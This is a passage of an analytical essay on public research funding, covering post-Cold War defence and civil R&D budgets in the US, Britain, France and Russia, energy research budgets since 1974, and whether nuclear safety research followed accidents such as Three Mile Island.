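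The explanations of earlier shifts lead to different predictions about defence research money after the Cold War. If military threat sets the balance between defence and civilian research, defence research should have shrunk, but this explanation doesn't predict who would get the savings. People who stress commercial rivalry would expect the savings to go to industry, since American alarm about Japan was near its height. On the budget-control view, cuts should have come quickly and replacement spending slowly, if at all.

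### American research money, 1989 to 2000

The figures below come from Knezo (2001), *Federal Research and Development*, a history of the Clinton years written for Congress. They are in billions of 2000 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Defence | Civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 54.4 | 25.7 | 80.1 |
| 1989 | 52.9 | 28.9 | 81.8 |
| 1993 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 82.2 |
| 1996 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 75.4 |
| 2000 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 83.3 |

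Funding figures for the years between 1989 and 2000 don't support the idea that money moved from defence to civil research. Comparing only those two years suggests a transfer because defence lost $10.4 billion and civil research gained $11.8 billion.

Between 1989 and 1993 the two amounts did match closely. But civil research had been growing by more than $1 billion a year since 1983, when the defence build-up was still under way, and in 1992 it grew by $1.9 billion while defence research stood still. The law was also in the way. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 set separate ceilings for defence and domestic spending in fiscal 1991 to 1993, so Congress could not use savings on a missile to pay for a telescope. (The negotiators who set the ceilings may have had a trade in mind, so the law doesn't rule out a transfer altogether.)

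From fiscal 1994 a single ceiling covered defence and civil spending, and Congress could move money between them. Defence research funding fell by another $6.8 billion by 1996, and civil research funding also fell, by $0.1 billion. At least half of the money that defence research had lost by 1996 therefore left the research budget. Congress was trying to close the budget deficit, and research had to compete with housing, transport and social programmes under the ceiling. After 1996 funding for both kinds of research grew, so neither had a net loss that could have been transferred to the other.

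Even at its low point in 1996, defence research was 40% larger than in 1980, when the Soviet Union was intact and had just invaded Afghanistan. Sapolsky and Gholz's argument that internal rivalry and a dislike of casualties keep American military research high explains this better than a simple link to the Soviet threat. The timing also fits that link poorly. Defence research barely changed between 1991 and 1993, the years around the Soviet collapse, then fell by 11% in President Clinton's first budget. Budgets lag behind events, but the change of president seems to have mattered.

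Nearly all of the cuts were in weapons development. The National Academies' *Appendix Tables* put the Department of Defense's spending on research, excluding development, at $4.3 billion in 1990 and $4.4 billion in 2000, adjusted for inflation. The person typically affected was an engineer working on a new aircraft, who could not easily have moved to a university laboratory even if funding had been available.

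### The Clinton plan

The Clinton campaign's *Technology* (1992) repeated Clinton's promise of a "revenue-neutral transfer", which would move money from defence research he thought unnecessary to civil and dual-use work. In February 1993, a month after taking office, he and Vice President Gore set out their plan in the White House's *Technology for America's Economic Growth* (1993). They argued that the country could no longer rely on firms picking up useful technology from defence by chance.

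The plan aimed to change the ratio of civil to military research spending from about 40:60 to 50:50. According to the Belfer Center's *Challenges to Technology Policy in a Changing World Economy*, this meant raising civil research spending from $27.9 billion in 1993 to $36.6 billion in 1998 while defence research spending declined.

Clinton's plan grouped dual-use research with civilian research, which made its goal easier to reach. A passage quoted by the American Institute of Physics compares "civilian and dual-use R&D" with "purely military R&D". A Pentagon project with commercial uses would therefore count toward the goal while remaining defence research in the official statistics. The administration could have closed part of the gap just by relabelling military projects as dual-use.

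The planned 31% rise in civil research funding would have been nearly a fifth after inflation. By Knezo's figures, the funding actually grew by less than 5% between 1993 and 1998. It matched defence research funding in fiscal 2001, Clinton's last budget, but mostly because of medical research, which was not the plan's main focus.

In March 1993 Clinton also announced a five-year programme of about $19 billion to help workers, towns and firms that depended on defence. *The Technology Reinvestment Project* (Schmidt 1993), an analysis for the Congressional Budget Office, shows that nearly half would go to new technology programmes outside the Department of Defense. These were to receive only $47 million in 1993 but $3.2 billion in 1997, so most of the plan depended on a Congress that voters had not yet elected.

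### The Technology Reinvestment Project

Congress had already created the eight programmes of the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) in 1992 and given them $480.7 million for fiscal 1993, a little over 1% of that year's defence research funding. Some programmes developed new dual-use technology, while others helped small firms adopt existing methods or paid for courses in manufacturing engineering.

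The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran the project with five civilian agencies. Firms had to apply in teams, pay at least half the cost, and show that the technology could survive commercially within five years without further federal money. In *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jay Stowsky gives the example of a generator for hybrid engines. It could save fuel in city buses and reduce the heat given off by tanks, making the tanks harder for infrared sensors to find.

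Firms submitted 2,850 proposals requesting $8.5 billion, according to *Putting Technology to Work for America's Future*. The administration announced the first 41 awards, worth $140 million, in October 1993. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported 251 contracts worth $820 million by March 1995, an average of about $3.3 million each.

Clinton called the project "Operation Restore Jobs", but the officials who designed it never saw it as a jobs programme. Schmidt reports an estimate that defence cuts would eliminate 1.4 million jobs between 1992 and 1998, and does not expect the technology programmes to reduce the layoffs much.

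Congress soon asked what the armed forces were getting for their money. *Technology Reinvestment Project* (Cooper, 1995), testimony from Congress's auditors, describes a check of 11 randomly chosen projects. Six clearly served a military need, such as cheaper night-vision sensors. The other five helped only indirectly. One company had received money to build explosive-powered rescue tools for car crashes, so that its weapons specialists would have work. It then decided that one of the tools would work better without explosives, and the Pentagon cut its funding by $254,000.

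Congress began restricting the project in September 1994, while Democrats still controlled it, by requiring the army, navy and air force to help choose what the project funded. After the Republicans won control in the November elections, the House voted to end the project. The Pentagon objected that it could no longer afford to develop every technology itself and needed commercial suppliers. The project continued, but in April 1995 Congress demanded that military representatives form a majority on the selection panels and that the Pentagon report the military need behind each new award. The agency stopped inviting proposals for education and for help to small firms. At the end of fiscal 1996 it replaced the project with a more military one.

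Stowsky thinks the project's good design made it politically weak. Open competition gave members of Congress little chance to steer money to their districts, and cost-sharing kept the grants small. Labour and peace groups, who had wanted jobs, lost interest. The Republican Congress expanded a simpler programme of advice centres for manufacturers, which had more than 40 centres in over 30 states.

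It is hard to say how much of the project counts as a reorientation. Its money stayed in the defence budget throughout, so even its most commercial work, such as an early internet marketplace, did not lower the defence share. The same had been true of SEMATECH.

### The Advanced Technology Program

The Advanced Technology Program was a clearer test of whether the government would pay for commercial research, because it sat in the Department of Commerce and needed no military justification. The Belfer Center describes it as the only federal programme that paid firms solely to speed up economic progress, without requiring them to work on a technology the government wanted for its own use. Companies proposed the projects, which had to be early-stage and useful across several industries. A single firm could receive up to $2 million over three years.

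Its budget grew from $67.5 million in fiscal 1993 to $430.6 million in 1995, while Democrats controlled Congress, according to the American Institute of Physics. Many Republicans called the program corporate welfare and tried to abolish it for fiscal 1996, but Clinton vetoed the bill.

The programme was then at risk of closure for more than a decade. Schacht (2005) notes in *The Advanced Technology Program* that from fiscal 2000 the House repeatedly passed initial budgets with no money for it, and that its funding never returned to the 1995 level. The Congressional Research Service's *The Technology Innovation Program* records that Congress replaced it in 2007 with a smaller programme for small and medium-sized firms, and that this programme received no money for 2012 and closed.

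The difficulty of assembling a majority had limited the programme, but it also made the programme hard to end. Clinton supported it and could veto attempts to end it, while the TRP depended on a defence budget that he was less willing to block. Even so, total research funding at the Department of Commerce, including weather and ocean research, grew by only about $0.5 billion between 1989 and 2000, equal to 5% of what defence research lost.

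### Medicine gained and a collider closed

Civil research funding grew by $6 billion after inflation between 1993 and 2000, and $5.95 billion of that increase went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Agency | 1989 | 1993 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 9.6 | 11.2 | 17.1 |
| NASA | 7.5 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Department of Energy (including weapons) | 8.0 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
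| National Science Foundation | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Department of Commerce | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

These are again billions of 2000 dollars from Knezo. NASA made the largest gain of the first four years but none afterwards.

Medical research appealed to both parties. Democrats liked public spending on health, and Republicans who opposed subsidies to firms generally accepted that the government should pay for basic research. In 1998 the Senate passed a non-binding amendment calling for the NIH budget to double within five years. Congress raised NIH research funding by 15% for fiscal 1999 and kept increasing it in the following years. The total NIH budget rose from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003.

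Little of this money can have come from defence, because defence funding was no longer falling. Tax receipts had risen with the economy, and the deficit had turned into a surplus. Congress got around its own spending ceilings by declaring some spending an emergency, and it raised the ceilings for 2001. Clinton's 1999 budget had proposed taking about $3.6 billion for civil research from a legal settlement with tobacco companies rather than from defence, but Congress rejected the settlement. The doubling ended during a new military build-up. According to NCSES figures, defence research funding grew by about a third after inflation between 2001 and 2003, and health research by about a fifth.

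Physicists did much worse. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, after spending roughly $2 billion on it. The collider was to smash protons together in a ring 87 kilometres around, under the Texas prairie. Its estimated cost had risen from about $4.4 billion to more than $10 billion, and foreign partners had paid for little of it. Four months before the cancellation, the House had saved the space station by a single vote.

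Some physicists blamed the 1993 cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider on the end of the Cold War, which removed competition with the Russians as a reason to build large machines. That may have played a part, but the project's overspending and the federal deficit would probably have been enough to end it. The money did not go to other physicists, since the Department of Energy's whole research budget shrank by 18% between 1993 and 1995.

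This civil project ended during the years of the peace dividend, which is hard to explain if money released from defence was available for other projects.

### Britain and France

Britain and France responded to the end of the Cold War at different speeds. British defence research spending had been falling since the mid-1980s, before the Soviet threat receded, partly because the Thatcher government worried that it was crowding out civil work. The decline continued steadily through the 1990s, and the defence share of public research money fell from about 44% in 1990 to 35.6% in 2000.

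France maintained its defence research spending until about 1992. It was still paying to develop the Rafale fighter and new nuclear missiles, and its governments wanted to make weapons without American help. It then cut spending quickly. Defence's share of French public research money fell from between 35% and 40% in 1990 to 21.4% in 2000.

Civil research budgets grew little in either country over the decade, when both governments were trying to control their deficits. If civil budgets had stayed flat, these shares would imply that British defence research fell by about 30% and French defence research by about half. The shares therefore fell mainly because defence research shrank, rather than because money moved to civil research or civil budgets grew. Britain's large increase in civil funding came after 2000.

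Britain also changed the ownership of its defence laboratories. In 1991 it merged the main non-nuclear ones into an agency that had to charge its customers, both military and civil. In 2001 it turned most of that agency into a company, QinetiQ, which it later sold. These changes let some military researchers do commercial work without any ministry redirecting its budget, though the Ministry of Defence remained by far the largest customer.

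### Russia

The Soviet Union had tried to plan its own conversion, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that it would turn some arms factories over to civil production. Military research probably made up well over half of all research in the country, so moving even part of it could have transformed civil science.

The first change in Russia was a steep fall in funding. In 1992 the new government cut its weapons purchases by about two-thirds, while prices rose roughly 26-fold. Research spending fell by around three-quarters after inflation between 1990 and 1995, and the number of researchers fell from about a million to about half a million. The decline affected civil institutes as well as military ones. Many scientists emigrated or went into business, while others stayed in their posts and were paid late or hardly at all.

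Foreign governments feared that some Soviet weapons scientists might sell their skills to countries that wanted nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In November 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in March 1994. It gave grants for civil projects to teams made up mostly of former weapons scientists and paid the individuals directly, so that their institutes could not keep the money.

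By 2000 the centre had committed roughly $300 million and supported tens of thousands of people. The grants were large for a physicist earning less than $100 a month, but the total was very small compared with what Russian science had lost. Many recipients kept their jobs at weapons institutes and worked on the grants part-time, so the centre changed how they spent some of their hours, but nobody could be sure what they did with the rest.

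Two other American programmes had the same aim. NASA agreed to pay Russia's space agency $400 million for work connected with the space station, which kept rocket engineers busy and gave Congress a new reason to fund the station. The Department of Energy paid for joint projects with weapons institutes, but American auditors reported in 1999 that only 37% of the money spent had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union. More than half had gone to the department's own laboratories, which had also lost work when defence spending fell after the Cold War.

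### Why so little of the money moved

| | Loss in defence research | Transfer to civil research | Separate civil growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $12.2 billion a year by 1996 | At most $6 billion, nearly all before 1994 | About $6 billion after 1996, mostly medical |
| Britain | Roughly 30% | Little | Little before 2000 |
| France | Roughly half | Little | Little |
| Russia | Most of it | Very little, and foreigners paid | None |

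The threat view correctly predicts the direction of change in all four countries, but it predicts the timing less well. British cuts began before the threat receded, and French cuts began a few years after. The threat view also cannot explain why the United States kept so much of its defence research money, because the remaining dangers, such as Iraq and North Korea, did not come close to replacing the Soviet Union.

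The rivalry view has the worst record of the three. In 1993 the United States had an apparent commercial rival in Japan, a shrinking military threat and a president who had promised to move research money from military to commercial aims. The programmes he chose for this were small even at their peak, and one of them was a Pentagon programme. Supporters of such programmes can reply that the test ended too soon. By the mid-1990s American firms had recovered and fear of Japan had faded, so the pressure meant to drive the change had gone before most of the money was due.

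Budget control explains more. As in 1969, the decision to cut was separate from the decision on how to spend the savings. This accounts for the missing billions of 1994 to 1996, but not for the choice of medicine once the surplus arrived. That choice depended on which field already had supporters in both parties.

The clearest case of defence money paying for civil research was the first American contribution to the Moscow centre, $25 million from the Pentagon's budget. Congress provided the money because it feared what unemployed weapons scientists might do.

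## What fifty years of energy research budgets show

Public budgets for energy research are better evidence of what moves funding than the end of the Cold War, when the military threat, the American deficit and the fear of Japan all changed within a few years of one another. The events that might have moved energy budgets were more spread out, so each could have had a distinct effect. Oil shocks struck in 1973 and 1979, and a financial crisis in 2008. China had become a major competitor in clean technology by about 2014, and in 2015 some twenty governments jointly promised to spend more on energy research.

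The stated aim of American energy research also changed several times. The research grew out of the atomic bomb program. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Atomic Energy Commission inherited the Manhattan Project's research in 1946 and made civilian nuclear power a major focus. After 1973 the main aim was a secure supply of fuel. Making energy cheaper and addressing climate change became aims later.

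Energy research budgets show what makes a government take up a new civil aim, and how long it keeps funding that aim after the alarm that prompted it has passed. They can't show how governments divide money between military and civil research, because nearly all energy research is civil.

### The series since 1974

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 oil shock, collects data on its members' public budgets for energy research, development and demonstration. Demonstration means building an early plant to prove that a technology works at scale, and it can cost far more than the earlier laboratory work.

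The table combines figures from several editions of the series. The oldest come from Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA says governments should restore energy spending* (2006). The later ones come from the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets 2020* (2020), the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* (2023) and, for 2023, the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

| Year | Members' budgets ($ billion) | In the prices of |
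|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 5.9 | not stated |
| 1980 | 15 | not stated |
| 1987 | 10 | not stated |
| 2003 | 9.2 | not stated |
| 2008 | about 16 | 2019 |
| 2009 | 23.9 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 21.5 | 2019 |
| 2022 | 24.6 | 2022 |
| 2023 | 26.5 | not stated |

The price bases differ, so the jump between 2003 and 2008 may be partly an artefact. The peak in 2009 is the American stimulus, which the series books entirely to that year. Budgets then fell every year from 2012 to 2016, according to ITIF's *Public Energy RD&D Budgets for IEA Members Increased in 2021* (2022), and rose again afterwards. (ITIF is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington.)

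The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) puts worldwide public spending on energy research, including China's, at about $55 billion in 2024, 70% more than in 2015 after inflation. It estimates that spending fell slightly in 2025.

Part of that growth may come from counting more. Revised data raised the European Union's own spending for 2023 from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion, by adding the ITER fusion project and awards for demonstration plants and early factories. The United States has sent the IEA no official figures since 2016, so the agency has to estimate them. (Its summary for 2022 also reports a 4% decrease and, one sentence later, a fifth consecutive year of increase.)

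### The oil shocks

On 19 October 1973 Arab oil producers began an embargo against the United States, and the price of oil quadrupled. Until then federal energy research had been small and mostly nuclear. Dooley (2008), in *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D*, puts the total at $2.45 billion in 1974 and $7.47 billion in 1980, in 2005 dollars. Some of the money went to fields the government had barely funded before.

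| Programme | Early budget ($ million) | Later budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 32 (1974) | 1,360 (1979) |
| Energy efficiency | 29 (1974) | 511 (1979) |
| Fossil fuels | 143 (1974) | 1,410 (1979) |
| Breeder reactor | 643 (1973) | 1,690 (1977) |

From 1977 to 1981, energy received more than 10% of federal research money. Energy Connects' *What Peaks and Dips in US Funding of Energy R&D Mean* puts it above health research in 1979 and at about a quarter of defence research. Little of this money can have come from the military, since most of the decline in defence and space research had happened by 1972, before the 1973 oil embargo.

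People were also worried about energy before the embargo. In spring 1973 Hammond, Metz and Maugh, whom Dooley quotes, were already writing about an energy crisis. They pointed to the great blackout of 1965, brownouts in 1971 and a shortage of heating oil in 1972, and blamed the neglect of coal research. Supporters of coal research therefore already had an argument for funding when Congress suddenly wanted to spend.

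Urgency affected the choice of projects. The government eventually spent about $4 billion on synthetic fuels, $2 billion on large solar demonstrations and nearly $16 billion on breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use. In 1978 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment complained that the fossil fuel programme would add little energy before 1985. It also criticised work on photovoltaic cells, which turn sunlight into electricity, as misplaced when solar water heaters were immediately available.

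In an April 2026 review of five decades of data, the OECD reports that the cost of installing large-scale photovoltaics fell from about $106 a watt in 1976 to $0.69 in 2024. It attributes part of the drop to sustained public research.

### The long decline

American spending fell from $7.47 billion in 1980 to $3.15 billion in 1988. This drop probably accounts for most of the fall in the IEA's total over roughly the same years, though the two series may use different prices.

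The common explanations for the decline in energy research fit the American dates only loosely. The usual one is that oil became cheap. The OECD adds the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and fading confidence in fusion. But energy's share of federal research had already halved by 1984, when the oil price had slipped but not yet collapsed and Chernobyl was two years away. Three Mile Island came early enough to matter, but it can't explain why solar and coal research shrank too.

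The Reagan administration's decision to leave demonstration plants to industry better explains the cuts. By the end of Reagan's second term, the breeder, synthetic fuel and large solar programmes had all closed. Cheap oil explains why nobody reversed the cuts. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* reports that the department's budget for energy technology fell by nearly 80% after inflation between 1978 and 1998, with large cuts in every major category.

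The Department of Energy also designs nuclear weapons, and the American Physical Society's *R&D Priorities Within the Department of Energy* calls 1982 to 1990 the department's "defense build-up years". Some energy money may have gone to weapons research, but far too little to explain the build-up.

The ratchet effect that economists describe after wars was weak in energy research. The US Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977, still exists, but it lost most of its energy technology budget within twenty years. Across the OECD, government research spending nearly tripled after inflation between 1981 and 2024, while spending on energy research only recently returned to its 1981 level, so energy's share must be little more than a third of what it was. IEA members' spending on energy research has roughly halved as a percentage of GDP since 1980.

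The mix of energy research changed more durably than the amount of funding. Nuclear power's share of IEA members' energy research budgets fell from 75% in 1974 to 20% in 2022. The share for fossil fuels grew first, in the 1980s and 1990s. Efficiency and renewables then rose from 7% each in 1990 to about 22% each in 2010.

The OECD thinks it was a mistake to let energy research fade after the 1970s. The IEA cites evaluations that found the benefits of several long-running American programmes were at least three times their costs. Both bodies want governments to spend more, though, and some of the cuts were probably wise. The American breeder programme was the most expensive of the crisis projects, and it did not produce a commercial breeder reactor.

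Domestic politics also affects how steady funding is. Baccini and Urpelainen (2012), in *Legislative fractionalization and partisan shifts to the left increase the volatility*, estimated each IEA member's expected spending between 1981 and 2007, then measured how far actual spending deviated from it. The deviation was larger where many parties shared the legislature and after governments moved to the left, but not after they moved to the right.

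Given Reagan's cuts, the result about left and right looks surprising, and so does the finding that American energy budgets were unusually stable. But the data start after the peak, and this measure counts a long, steady decline as stable because it is easy to predict, even if the programme is disappearing.

### Crisis, cooperation and competition

In *Energy innovation funding and institutions in major economies*, Meckling and colleagues (2022) investigated why energy research was growing again in the 2000s. They studied the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Britain from 2000 to 2018, using one dataset on budgets and another on 57 public institutions that work on energy innovation.

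The researchers compared three possible causes. "Crisis" meant stimulus spending after the 2008 financial crash. "Cooperation" meant Mission Innovation, whose members pledged at the 2015 Paris climate conference to try to double their public spending on clean-energy research within five years. "Competition" meant China's rise in clean technology. According to the University of Cambridge, China's research spending in this field grew at double-digit rates in all but one year between 2003 and 2014.

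Meckling and colleagues associate the Mission Innovation pledge with abrupt growth in clean-energy research, and competition from China with gradual growth. They associate the stimulus only with growth in fossil and nuclear research. Oil prices do not explain the pattern, because clean-energy research kept growing when oil became cheaper after 2008.

UC Berkeley's *New Study Examines Drivers of Government Investment in Energy Innovation* reports that the energy research budgets of the seven economies other than India rose from $10.9 billion in 2001 to $20.1 billion in 2018. Multiplying these totals by the shares the two universities report gives rough amounts for each type of energy. Clean energy here includes renewables, efficiency, storage and hydrogen, and fossil fuel is the remainder.

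| | 2001 ($ billion) | 2018 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | 5.0 | 12.7 | +7.7 |
| Nuclear | 4.6 | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| Fossil fuel | 1.3 | 2.6 | +1.3 |

Nuclear research stayed about level in dollars, while most of the new money went to clean energy. Meckling and colleagues write that clean energy grew at the expense of nuclear, which is true of budget shares, since nuclear's fell from 42% to 24%. The combined dollar figures show growth rather than a transfer, though individual countries may have moved money from one to the other. China alone added about $1.6 billion a year of fossil fuel research, so the other six economies together probably cut theirs.

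The finding on stimulus seems odd because the American stimulus of 2009 put about $90 billion into clean energy. One of the study's authors says in Cipher's *Global 'coopetition' accelerates public investment in energy innovation* (2022) that the recession had no statistically significant effect on clean-energy research across the major economies. Much of the $90 billion presumably paid for installing equipment, not research. A one-year increase in a single country is also hard to detect in an estimate covering eight.

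The oil shocks had a different effect, bringing the first American programmes in solar power and energy efficiency. A recession favours established technologies because governments have a reason to spend quickly on whatever is ready, whereas an oil embargo gives them a reason to look for alternatives to oil. These crises are too different to treat as one category, so the study's result for 2008 should not be applied to 1973.

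The evidence on competition comes partly from institutions. The share that listed competitiveness and economic growth as a goal rose by 14 percentage points after 2014. Partnerships between government and business made up 39% of institutions before 2014, and 63% of those that governments set up or repurposed from 2015 onwards. Government reports also increasingly cited China to justify spending, although one example, American investment after the 2008 crash, could equally have been a response to the crisis.

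Chinese competition increased research on onshore wind turbines in the major economies, but not on solar panels. Solar panels are easier to ship, and cheap Chinese ones bankrupted many American and European makers. The American and European governments then spent less on solar research for several years. Rivalry may raise a research budget only while a domestic industry still exists to ask for it.

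### Whether the pledge caused the growth

Eight countries is a very small sample, and it is effectively smaller still for Mission Innovation. All eight joined at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison. Anything else that changed around 2015, such as the Paris Agreement or the end of a long slump in energy budgets, would look much like an effect of the pledge.

The data are also weakest in the years that matter most. The IEA's figures for the United States are estimates from 2016 onwards. Japan's figures include an extra $0.4 billion from 2018, when the series began to count the country's environment ministry.

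There is still a reasonable case that the pledge had some effect. The IEA's *Declining energy research budgets are a cause for concern* (2017) recorded a fourth straight year of decline in 2016, the year after governments signed the pledge, so they were not simply endorsing a rise already under way. The growth that followed in the eight economies lasted at least three years, and governments attributed it to Mission Innovation in their documents.

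But a minister who had already decided to spend more would have gladly signed the pledge and then cited it in the budget. American clean-energy research grew by an estimated 13% in 2019, even though the president had announced that he would leave the Paris Agreement, so Congress evidently had its own reasons to fund it. In smaller countries, one project can account for the whole increase. Norway's budget jumped in 2019 largely because of a single floating wind farm.

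Many members of Mission Innovation didn't increase their spending at all. ITIF's *Global Energy Innovation Index* (2019; copy from the smart-buildings association ASHB, 2020) lists nine countries and the European Union as spending less than in 2015. The list includes France and South Korea, two of Meckling's eight. Together, the members missed their goal of doubling spending by 2020, and the second phase dropped the first phase's specific targets. ITIF's *Mission Innovation Phase 2* (2023) called the initiative "mostly talk with little action" and complained that members reported their spending badly.

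These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because ITIF counts countries, most of them small, while Meckling and colleagues look at the largest budgets, where growth in a few places can outweigh cuts in others. The pledge probably helped where clean-energy research already had strong supporters, who could hold their governments to it, and did little elsewhere. Comparing governments' budget plans from before November 2015 with what they later spent would be a better test of the pledge's effect than the yearly totals.

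### Security again

The aim of energy research has since moved back toward energy security, as in 1973. In the IEA's latest survey of energy experts and practitioners, 80% put energy security among the top three reasons for innovation in 2025, ahead of reducing greenhouse gas emissions. The US federal budget for energy research fell by 8% that year, and the administration paused or cancelled some spending while it reviewed its priorities.

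Research that serves several aims is more likely to survive such a change. A battery laboratory can present its work as a way to use less foreign oil, cut emissions or compete with China, and armies want batteries for drones. Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, has little to offer a government that has lost interest in the climate. In 2025 several large first-of-a-kind projects in fields such as direct air capture and low-emission steel needed emergency funding or cut jobs, though this was partly due to rising costs.

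## Whether safety research needs an accident first

Supporters of coal research already had an argument for funding it when the 1973 oil embargo brought researchers the money. An accident may do the same for safety research. It can be a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. According to the best-known theory, such an event opens a short period in which already prepared proposals can pass.

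Two accounts rival the theory that safety research needs an accident first. One is that the people who want a research programme reserve a fixed share of its money early on for studying its risks or social effects, so that others will consent to the rest. The other is that accidents produce rules and inspectors but little research. The accident theory explains nuclear power poorly, though most people would expect it to do well there.

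### How an accident could open a window

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In *Current Trends in Multiple Streams Research*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it as dividing policymaking into separate streams of problems, policies and politics. Officials worry about problems, specialists work on proposals even if nobody has asked for them, and elections and the public mood change the politics. Occasionally a "policy window" lets somebody join the three streams. According to a summary in the Commons Library, the window closes when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, an important official leaves or no single proposal emerges. A specialist who starts writing a proposal after the accident may therefore miss the window.

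Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law, while the intangible effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, added that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event, as when an oil company tries to limit discussion of a spill to the tanker that leaked.

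Kingdon was explaining how issues reach the political agenda, a stage that comes before setting a research budget. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* lists the application of his framework to later stages of policymaking among the advances of the past decade. The theory still implies a pattern that could be checked against budgets. Funding for safety research should grow slowly before an accident, jump soon afterwards, and go to projects that somebody had already proposed. If set-asides matter more than accidents, the money should arrive near the start of a programme and grow with it. If accidents mainly produce regulation, spending on inspectors should grow faster than spending on research.

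### The emergency-cooling dispute

American reactor safety research became large before any American power reactor had a famous accident. The main worry was that a big pipe would break and the water cooling the fuel would escape. Even after the chain reaction stopped, the fuel would still produce enough heat to melt itself. Emergency pumps were supposed to flood the reactor in time. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the break instead of reaching the simulated fuel.

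The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued interim rules for emergency cooling in 1971. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, challenged the rules. The resulting hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and filled more than 20,000 pages. Some of the commission's own experts testified that they did not trust the calculations behind the rules, and critics complained that the commission had neglected ordinary reactors in favour of the breeder reactor. In 1973 the commission's new head, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from the division developing the breeder. Congress then split up the commission, and in 1975 a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened with a legally required research office.

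The new office inherited the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho where engineers would simulate a broken pipe to see whether emergency cooling worked. Planning had begun in the early 1960s, and the first test with nuclear fuel took place in December 1978. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* puts NRC research at $52 million in fiscal 1975 and $209 million at its peak in 1981, with LOFT the most expensive item.

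The commission chose LOFT, a project to study broken pipes, long before the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. That fire started when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle ignited the plant's cables. The scare may still have helped safety research.

The government seems to have funded this research more to win consent for reactors than because of an accident, though nobody promised safety a fixed share of the money. Opponents used hearings to make the commission defend its calculations, and the government needed better evidence to keep licensing reactors.

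### The Rasmussen study

In 1972 the commission also asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to direct a study of how likely a serious accident was. The NRC published it in October 1975. Rasmussen's team drew trees of possible events, each starting with a fault and branching wherever a safety system might work or fail. They multiplied the chances along each branch to get the chance of reaching its end.

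Suppose a certain fault happens once in 10 years at each reactor, a valve then sticks one time in 50, and the operators misread the result one time in 20. The chance of the whole sequence at one reactor in a given year is 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 10,000. With 100 reactors, it should happen about once a century. This calculation is valid only if each later probability is estimated given the failures before it, since a failure that confuses the operators may also disable a pump needed later.

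Rasmussen's team studied two plants and concluded that much of the risk came from small leaks and transients (disturbances such as a sudden loss of the water that carries heat away). But most research money was going to large breaks. In their 1977 and 1978 reports to Congress, the NRC's independent safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, asked for more work on transients.

In 1978, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that Rasmussen's reactor safety study had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, an accident of roughly the kind the study had emphasised occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

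### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor. A relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

Less than four months after the accident, the NRC's research office asked for another $29.8 million. In *Comments on the NRC Safety Research Program Budget* (1979), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported roughly that sum but complained that few of the requests, even then, gave enough weight to transients and small leaks. The committee repeated its earlier advice and added a longer list of research topics, including what happens to a melted core and how to help operators diagnose a fault. This closely fits Kingdon's account, because the advisers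 already had a proposal and the accident drew attention to it.

The effect on the total was much smaller. The table's figures come from NRC's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) and *FY 1987 Budget Testimony* (1986), and are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| | 1979, actual | 1981, requested | 1987, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 157.4 | 228.2 | 113.5 |
| Inspection and enforcement | 34.4 | 53.9 | 98.6 |
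| Reactor regulation | 49.8 | 69.4 | 79.8 |
| Whole agency | 325.8 | 468.5 | 405.0 |
| Research share | 48% | 49% | 28% |

Research funding had roughly doubled after inflation between 1975 and 1979. The 1975 figure probably leaves out some staff costs, so a more exact comparison would be unreliable. The request for 1981 was 45% above the 1979 figure, but prices rose by about a quarter in those two years, so the real increase was about 16%. Growth therefore seems to have slowed after the accident. Even the estimated rise of $46.7 million in 1980 was larger than the extra money the research office had asked for.

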